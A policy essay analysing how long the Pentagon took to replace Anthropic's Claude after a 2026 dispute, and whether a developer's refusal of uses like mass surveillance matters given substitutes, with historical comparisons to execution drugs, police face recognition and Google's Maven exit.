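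The Marine Corps had dropped Claude from Maven much earlier. In *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part*, Rozouvan and Barton quote a colonel who attributed the decision to the department's guidance. But an organisation can stop using a model long before it has a working replacement.

The department did most of the job in about half the shortest time Saunders had suggested. Hegseth's January strategy may have helped. In it, he told officials to weigh risks as if they were at war and created a monthly board that could waive requirements that Congress hadn't written into law. Quick approval can also be less careful, and outsiders can't check the reviews.

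### Where the months went

OpenAI, Google and xAI all had models at or near the frontier when the search began, so the lag was close to zero and almost all of the wait was switching time. Part of that time was spent on approval. The eight agreements the Pentagon announced covered networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its ratings for secret and top-secret data, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether all eight companies already had full permission to operate there. Michael told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 19 May, in *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), that the department had signed virtually all the leading developers. About a week later, Bloomberg found that Maven still relied on Claude.

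Kahn told Scientific American that software changes inside the Pentagon could be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven. People familiar with the system told Reuters that it contained prompts and workflows (automated series of tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. In the Pentagon's trials, models answered the same prompts differently, and testers got the best results by rewriting the prompts for each model.

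Operators also had to adjust, because they had learned from experience which of Claude's answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users had the most to relearn because they had built the most elaborate workflows.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to do the same, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline.

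The department's GenAI.mil portal provides a second measure of how long switching takes. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. The dispute kept Claude off it. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August, almost nine months after the portal opened, although it is unclassified and neither developer was refusing this work.

Updating a model from a supplier the Pentagon already uses can be much quicker. A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The official spoke anonymously and was defending the department against claims that it was slow, but a short delay is plausible because Google's models had been on the portal for months.

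Switching therefore takes much longer with a new supplier than with an existing one. A government relying on a supplier four months behind the frontier would get a new ability about ten and a half months late if it had to bring that supplier in at the Pentagon's pace, but little more than four months late if it was already running the supplier's earlier models.

This makes a future refusal weaker than Anthropic's was. In February, the Pentagon depended on one frontier model for its classified work and had to bring in others. Once several are in place, a company that refuses can expect the department to move much of its work within days or weeks. Lockheed Martin, a large military contractor, already expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude in March because no part of its work depended on a single supplier.

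Kahn told DefenseScoop that access to several models also helps users learn, because they can compare answers and see that the systems work differently. The remaining obstacle is work built around one model, such as the workflows in Maven. Hegseth's strategy is meant to reduce that obstacle too, by requiring systems whose parts other companies can replace without the main contractor's help.

### What users thought of the replacements

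In March, the people who spoke to Reuters mostly thought the Pentagon was giving up a better tool. One IT contractor said Claude "is the best" and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. That would be a serious fault in intelligence work, where an analyst needs to know whether a changed answer reflects new evidence. An official said some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

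By September, Michael was instead saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both.

Michael had an incentive to say so. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, the department was defending its decision in court, and reporting that the new tools were worse would have made the designation look harmful. He was also passing on the opinions of users he didn't name. But the contractors also had a reason to exaggerate how good Claude was, since they faced months of extra work if it was removed.

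The two accounts could also both be true, because the models had changed in the meantime. The contractor's complaint concerned a version of Grok from March or earlier, and by August Grok 4.6 was close to the frontier. Michael specified newer versions of ChatGPT but didn't say which version of Claude the users had in mind. If they remembered one from early 2026, their preference shows mainly that newer models were better.

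Grok's speed matters for some missions, but fast answers aren't necessarily correct. Michael himself said each model had different strengths depending on the mission.

The Pentagon's trials could have settled some of this. They began three days after Hegseth's declaration, with 25 "power users" in five regional commands, on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official told Bloomberg that some participants had expected to prefer Anthropic, but there was less resistance to other models than the department had feared. The official declined to share scores or rankings, though the Pentagon might publish a final evaluation.

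Even published rankings from 25 people would leave a lot of doubt about which model was better. If each person had to choose between two equally good models, a split of 15 to 10 or wider would occur by chance about 42% of the time. At least 18 of the 25 would have to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a trial of this size would probably not detect a small difference in quality.

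There is no known public comparison of the work before and after the switch. A good one would give both models the same intelligence reports and have analysts grade the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the replacements were good enough for the department to keep using them in wartime. They could have been somewhat worse than Claude, or better.

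### The 30-day goal

Hegseth's January strategy states that the military can't work with models that are "months or years old". It directs officials to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases.

Taken literally, the goal limits switching time but not lag. A company whose best model is a year behind the frontier can meet it by delivering that model within 30 days of its release. The phrase "latest and greatest" suggests that Hegseth also wanted a short lag, but the strategy sets no limit on lag.

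The same document called for models without usage restrictions. In February, the department gave up the model that many of its staff considered the best rather than accept Anthropic's two exceptions. This suggests that Hegseth cared more about unrestricted terms than about a small lead in ability.

He gave up less than it may seem, though. Claude stayed in use during the phase-out, so the military never had to fight without a frontier model. Michael expected rivals to produce something similar to Anthropic's best models every month or two. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, also got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the meantime. The choice would have been much harder if the only alternative had been a year-old model.

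Officials can do far less on government systems than the strategy describes. One of them told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the software around the models. Other programs couldn't call a model through GenAI.mil, the official couldn't build agents on it, and it couldn't access the official's inbox.

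This is one person's impression, and it compares different models and different software. It also seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's statement in May that people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal, unless the official meant agents that can work across other programs. But if the complaint is at all typical, many employees would gain more from connecting the current models to their email and files than from getting a newer model within 30 days.

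### Would an older model have done?

The Pentagon never had to rely on a supplier far behind the frontier, but two details of the case are relevant to what would have happened if it had.

Defense One counted a weaker model among those on the classified networks. In principle, the Pentagon could have moved Claude's work to it straight away. Instead it treated the loss of Claude as an emergency, and some staff went back to Excel. The model may not have been good enough, but those staff may not have had access to it, and nobody had built Maven's workflows around it. The episode is some evidence that a replacement needs more than availability on the right network, but we can't infer much from it about how good the model has to be.

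The military used Claude on classified networks from about the end of 2024. A supplier 14 months behind the frontier in February 2026 would have been roughly level with the best models of that time, so it could presumably have done Claude's early work, such as summarising documents. Users had since come to expect more from Claude Gov and later versions and would have noticed a loss, but many of them had once found models of that earlier standard useful.

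Neither point applies directly to the two purposes that Anthropic refused. Public accounts of the switch describe intelligence analysis, targeting support, programming and paperwork, all of which the department was already doing with Claude. They don't describe a replacement model conducting mass surveillance or running a weapon without human control. The 17 former officials complained in their brief that the department hadn't explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance, or how it could do so lawfully.

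Replacing Anthropic also didn't give the Pentagon all the permissions that Anthropic had withheld. OpenAI first accepted the demand for all lawful uses, but after its staff and the public protested, it amended the agreement to add protections against domestic surveillance. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

xAI was the most willing supplier. A source told Axios in February that it had accepted all lawful use at every level of classification. It was also the only frontier developer to make a full bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, and excluded drone control and target selection. For fully autonomous weapons, then, the Pentagon's choice of frontier developers may have been much narrower than the list of companies that replaced Claude.

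## What is a delay worth?

The Pentagon lined up a substitute for Claude within hours of declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but took more than six months to move most of its classified work off Claude. If a refusal only delays the government in getting the tool it wants, the value of that refusal depends on what other people can do with the extra time.

### The futility argument

The case against refusing has four premises:

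1. A willing supplier has the ability the government wants, or soon will.
2. The government will use that supplier's model for the refused purpose.
3. The result will be as bad as if the refusing developer had supplied its own model.
4. The refusing developer loses the influence it would have had as a supplier.

If the first three are true, refusing changes nothing. If the fourth is true as well, refusing makes things slightly worse.

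The argument is much older than AI. Glover's philosophy paper *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) examines a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* gives a later example from Hong Kong, where police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014. Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the gas's British origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought it from the United States.

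Glover points out that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer, since somebody will always take that job too. But he thinks the argument is hard to answer for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't answer it, because a full description of the scientist's act includes the fact that an equally qualified replacement is waiting. If every scientist in that position took the job, the result would be the same as if they had all refused and their replacements had taken it.

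Glover has a better answer to people who say that their own contribution is too small to matter. Suppose 100 bandits each steal one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers lose their lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies one component of a surveillance system can't excuse itself by saying that the component is small. But this doesn't answer a company that says a rival would supply an identical component, because then the total harm is the same whether or not the company supplies it.

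### Will a willing supplier have the ability soon?

A willing supplier can usually still defeat others' refusal on threshold tasks, since most estimates of the lag are between three and ten months, but on competitive tasks it may always be too late.

The answer also depends on what other developers decide. Kagan (2011) describes cases in which many people together cause a bad result, although no single person's act seems to make a difference. Suppose four companies have suitable models, and each would refuse if it thought refusing would work. If each expects the others to supply the government, all four will supply it. Each is then correct that its own refusal would have changed nothing, but only because the others reasoned the same way.

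Developers also have to decide before they know whether a substitute will appear. Christensen imagines an arms seller who has good reason to think nobody else offers the same weapons, sells them anyway, and later learns that somebody else did. The sale made no difference, but the seller had strong reasons not to make it. A developer is in much the same position if it agrees to supply a government because a rival has announced a model but not yet released it.

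### Will the government use it, and will the result be as bad?

A government that has fought a developer over a use of AI will probably turn to another supplier for it, and the law may not prevent this. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that readers who studied American national security law found wide loopholes in the rules on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Still, a public refusal can change the terms the next company accepts. OpenAI added protections against domestic surveillance to its Pentagon contract after staff and the public protested, and they would have had much less to protest about if Anthropic had quietly signed.

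Christensen notes that an extra seller may push down prices, which lets an oppressive government buy more weapons. Something similar could happen with AI if a government can make two suppliers compete for its business. He also argues that a sale can harm a regime's victims through what it expresses, and that this harm adds to the material harm rather than replacing harm another seller would have done.

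A worse substitute may not be better for the victims, though. Christensen's *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* discusses Syrian fighters who used makeshift catapults to throw explosives. More accurate weapons might have killed fewer bystanders, but they would also have helped the fighters achieve their other aims. Likewise, a weaker surveillance model might find fewer dissidents but accuse more people who have done nothing.

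### Does refusing cost the developer its influence?

British ministers used the influence argument to defend arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. Jeremy Hunt, then foreign secretary, wrote that ending the sales would make Britain irrelevant to the course of the war. Christensen tests this argument by asking what would have happened if Britain had stopped selling. Another country might have replaced it and gained similar influence, the Saudis might have fought on with nobody to restrain them, or they might have been less able to fight. He concludes that it is implausible that Britain used its influence to do enough good to offset the harm.

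The argument also fits badly with the claim that suppliers are easy to replace. If a government can switch to another model within weeks, it can also switch when a cooperative supplier starts to object. A supplier has much influence only if losing it would hurt the government, and in that case its refusal would hurt too.

Refusing can certainly hurt a company. Dwarkesh Patel lists some of a president's other means of pressure in *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). The federal government issues permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces competition law, and has contracts with the companies that provide Anthropic's chips and funding. But Anthropic kept some influence, since the National Security Agency was using its Mythos model within months.

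Glover mainly answers the futility argument by counting the side effects of refusing. The scientist who turns down the job can do something more useful, can criticise the research without looking like a hypocrite, and makes the research slightly less respectable among colleagues. Sometimes these effects reinforce themselves, which he calls a spiral. In a run on a currency, for example, each person who sells makes others more likely to sell. Similarly, each developer that refuses makes it easier for the next to refuse, and refusing looks more pointless whenever one supplies.

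Glover accepts that side effects won't always decide the matter, and that an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. Glover contrasts ordinary people with somebody like Bertrand Russell, whose example could influence many others. A leading AI developer is more like Russell in this respect.

Some people would refuse even if refusing had no side effects. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world but not through him. Glover admires people who live by it but worries that their refusal to take part in wrongdoing harms others. A developer who holds this principle can refuse without claiming to have delayed anybody.

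### Patel's argument for laws and norms

Patel accepts much of the futility argument about surveillance. He expects many others to be able to train a model as good as any frontier model within 12 months of it. If the three leading companies refused to help with mass surveillance in 2027, the government could use an open model in 2028. He therefore thinks individual companies' courage can't solve the problem, and that a free society needs laws and norms against such uses. He compares them to the norm that developed after the Second World War against using nuclear weapons.

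His estimate of 12 months is, if anything, cautious. He still praises Anthropic because he thinks its refusal helps establish the norm. On this view, a refusal matters mainly because it may persuade people that the use is wrong before the technology becomes ordinary.

The nuclear comparison has limits, because a norm or law does little good if nobody can see when a government breaks it. Everyone would know if a country used a nuclear weapon, but a government can run a surveillance programme for years without its citizens noticing. Patel himself cites the National Security Agency's secret collection of American phone records, which the government justified with a broad reading of the 2001 Patriot Act.

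Patel also worries that a powerful AI regulator would give a future government a new way to pressure developers. He prefers laws against specific destructive uses and laws on how the government itself may use AI. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* looks at the contracts and similarly argues that no contract was going to stop the government from misusing AI, and that Congress needs to set rules that apply regardless of whose model an agency uses.

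### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, sees the same interval as time for defence. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she defines an adaptation buffer as the time between when a frontier model gains a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. She thinks that trying to stop an ability from ever spreading would be ineffective and oppressive, because the cost of matching it falls so quickly. She thinks society should instead use the buffer to prepare, for example by helping power companies improve their security before hackers have the new tools.

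Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to delay the spread of an ability for a limited time, which is also what a refusal does. The other is to forecast abilities earlier, so that preparation can start sooner. If people see an ability coming W months before a frontier model has it, then with a lag of L months and a switching time of D months they have

W + L + D

months before the government can use it. Suppose a new law takes 24 months. With a lag of four months and a government that can switch immediately, people need 20 months' warning. If the government needs seven months to switch, they need 13.

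Toner is writing about terrorists and criminals, and a government can organise the defence against them. When the government is the danger, its agencies are unlikely to prepare the public against it, so legislators, judges, journalists and makers of encrypted software have to, with much less money. Toner also warns that very fast progress could make the buffer too short even for ordinary threats.

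### How four months compares with courts and legislatures

| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Temporary court order for Anthropic after the Pentagon's declaration | 1 month |
| Ruling that the Pentagon's actions were illegal | 6 months |
| Appeals court ruling against Anthropic | 7 months |
| Appeals court ruling against bulk collection of phone records, after civil liberties lawyers sued | 23 months |
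| Law ending that collection, after Edward Snowden revealed it in June 2013 | 24 months |
| Full term of Congress | 24 months |

A four-month delay is long enough for a court to block a government's action temporarily, but too short for anything else in the table. Ten months is long enough for a fuller ruling, but not for passing a law if that takes as long as it did in the phone records case.

Congress' response to the 2026 dispute followed a similar pattern. Less than four months after the Pentagon's declaration, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) covered the committee's approval in July.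 The provision still wasn't law in mid-October, almost eight months after the declaration. The full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards.

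A delay might instead include an election. America holds federal elections every 24 months, so a delay of L months that starts at a random time has an L/24 chance of including one, or 17% for four months and 42% for ten. But voters can only respond to a dispute that is public, and the court cases in the table began after somebody had made the issue public.

A short delay can matter if the decision is close. Astral Codex Ten argues that the public should at least have a chance to think about AI surveillance before the government adopts it. Four months is enough for hearings, reporting and protest, which can persuade a government to drop a plan it hasn't started. It is harder to end a programme that agencies already depend on.

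### More people who have to cooperate

A delay also keeps a government dependent on people for longer. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) notes that about 1% of East Germany's population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff.

Patel gives two examples of why human staff matter. East German border guards refused to fire on the crowds in 1989, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and didn't report it as an attack. If a weaker model needs more people to check its work, there are more people who might object. But most staff in most surveillance agencies have done their jobs, so adding a few reviewers doesn't guarantee that any of them will object.

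### Execution drugs

Drug companies have been refusing American governments for longer than AI developers have. Until 2010, most states' lethal injections began with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic. Its only American maker, Hospira, planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that the drug wouldn't be used in executions. Hospira couldn't promise that, and in January 2011 it stopped making the drug.

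| Substitute | First use in an execution | Time after Hospira's decision | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentobarbital | December 2010 | One month before | A similar drug |
| Pentobarbital made to order by a pharmacy | October 2012 | 21 months | Similar, but less tightly regulated |
| Midazolam | October 2013 | 33 months | A sedative, with a disputed ability to prevent pain |
| Nitrogen gas | January 2024 | 13 years | A new method, with little evidence on suffering |

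States that could get pentobarbital hardly had to wait, because Oklahoma had already used it. In July 2011 Lundbeck, the drug's Danish manufacturer, restricted distribution to keep it out of prisons. Some states turned to small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, and others to midazolam. In 2014, executions with midazolam went badly in three states, taking about 25 minutes in Ohio, 43 minutes in Oklahoma and almost two hours in Arizona. The Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the drug in 2015, by five votes to four.

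US executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, but rose above 40 again in 2025. The drug shortage explains only part of the fall, since juries were also imposing fewer death sentences. The shortage's effect varied widely by state. Texas kept finding pentobarbital and carried out 13 of the country's 28 executions in 2015. Indiana executed nobody between 2009 and December 2024, when it resumed after spending about $900,000 on drugs. Ohio had no executions from July 2018 to the end of 2025, and its governor blamed the difficulty of getting drugs.

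In Ohio, the governor also feared that drug companies would stop selling medicines to the state for its other patients. An AI developer could have similar leverage over a government that uses its models everywhere, if the developer were willing to withdraw them even from uses it supports.

Refusal did have an effect in this case, since some prisoners lived for years longer. But states executed others with worse substitutes, and those prisoners may have suffered more. States also passed laws to hide their suppliers' names, which made it harder for courts and reporters to check the drugs. No group of companies could permanently withhold nitrogen, which makes up 78% of the air, and the same is true of an open-weight model.

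### Police face recognition

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies withdrew face recognition from American police within four days. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition on 8 June. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its software on 10 June, and a day later Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until a national law regulated the technology. The sequence looked like one of Glover's upward spirals, although the protests pushed all three companies in the same direction.

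Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress enough time to write rules. Congress passed no such law in that year or the next four. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021.

Police had good substitutes from the first day, because specialist suppliers already dominated the market. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested many of their algorithms, and in its 2019 results the Japanese company NEC ranked first, with an error rate of 0.5% when searching a database of 12 million people. Clearview AI ranked in the top ten of nearly 100 suppliers in 2021. Amazon hadn't submitted its product to NIST by the 2019 tests, so nobody knew whether police had lost the best tool.

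NIST's tests mostly use clearer photos than a shop's security camera takes, so real searches go wrong more often. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a search with software that used algorithms from NEC and another specialist, Rank One. The photo was poor and the police work was careless, and using a highly ranked supplier did not prevent the mistake.

In 2023, Clearview's chief executive claimed that American police had run almost a million searches with its software. The three companies' refusals therefore did little to reduce the supply of face recognition to police. They may have done more to strengthen the norm against its use. Boston banned the city's use of face recognition two weeks after Microsoft's announcement, and Maine passed strict statewide limits in 2021. But San Francisco had banned city use in 2019, before any of the three companies withdrew,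 so the movement for such laws didn't depend on their refusals.

The limits were also easy to reverse. Virginia's restrictions on local police took effect in July 2021, and a year later a new law allowed many uses again if the algorithm scored at least 98% in NIST's tests. This is the closest of the three historical cases to pure futility, because the companies that left had a small share of the business and their competitors were just as good.

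### Google and Project Maven

Google announced in June 2018 that it wouldn't renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage program, and the contract ended the following March. By the end of 2019, Palantir had reportedly taken over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft also had roles. The handover seems to have taken months.

The replacement wasn't very accurate even much later. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that, according to the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

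These numbers show that the military didn't need a very accurate system. One officer told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That month, American forces used Maven to help find targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. The numbers don't show that Google's departure made Maven worse, because they come from almost six years later and nobody knows how well a Google system would have done in the same conditions.

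Google's exit had more effect inside the company. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and in October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit those principles. It removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Too few rivals had adopted the same norm for Google to lose much by dropping it.

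### Losing the supplier's oversight

When a government switches to a downloaded model, no outside company can see how the government uses it or end its access. This protects an agency that wants to watch citizens, but it also protects citizens who use such models. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, raises the worry that the Pentagon can use them for any purpose. His guest, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, also sees them as an "insurance policy" for citizens, whom a government might cut off from closed models.

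Suppose a use would do the same amount of harm every month for N months, until a law ends it. A supplier's oversight would prevent a share q of that harm. If the developer supplies the model, (1 − q)N months' worth of harm remains. If it refuses, the government starts L months later with an unsupervised model and does N − L months' worth. Refusing therefore leads to less harm when

L / N > q.

With a four-month delay and a law arriving after 24 months, refusing is better unless oversight would prevent more than 17% of the harm. If the law takes five years, that threshold falls to 7%. If it arrives within four months, refusing prevents all of the harm. The calculation leaves out any difference in quality between the two models and the chance that refusing brings the law forward, which would make refusing more attractive.

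The value of q depends heavily on the contract. Anthropic told a court that it couldn't see how the Pentagon used its models after deployment, so the government lost little monitoring by dropping it. OpenAI has filters in the cloud and security-cleared staff involved in the work. Windows on Theory argues that OpenAI's agreement should be judged more by those safeguards and the company's ability to monitor use than by the contract's wording. If the safeguards and monitoring work, a future government that switched from OpenAI to a downloaded model would escape a real check.

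Lambert also doubts that weights alone can replace a service like Claude. He guesses that running a very large open model could take 80 servers at $100,000 a day, plus tools and expertise. A government could pay this, and it would probably hire contractors whose employees could see at least some of the work. Those employees would be less independent than a developer with other customers, but they might still report abuses.

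### Should elected governments set the limits?

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, objects to refusals on democratic grounds. He asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military (quoted in Wiblin 2026). Even a simple rule against targeting civilians requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian, and Luckey doesn't want a supplier to have a say in that.

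This is a serious objection, especially when the supplier can cut off a system during a war. Patel, who supports Anthropic's red lines, says he too would have declined its terms if he had run the Pentagon. No military can safely depend on technology that a contractor may switch off, and voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president.

Wiblin agrees that the Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract and found another supplier. He objects to punishing a company for declining to sell, and argues that democracy requires people to be free to refuse work they think wrong. He cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' restrictions on military use of their tools as to say the military should use them however it wants. These answers don't suggest that the public thinks Anthropic took something away from it, though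 poll answers about an unfamiliar contract are weak evidence of a settled view, and one poll can't replace an election.

The democratic objection is also hard to combine with the futility argument, because a refusal that changes nothing takes no decision away from voters. The objection is strongest against a group of companies that together have the only usable models and refuse indefinitely. It is much weaker against a single company whose refusal delays the government by four months, because Congress can use that time to authorise the programme, restrict it or do nothing.
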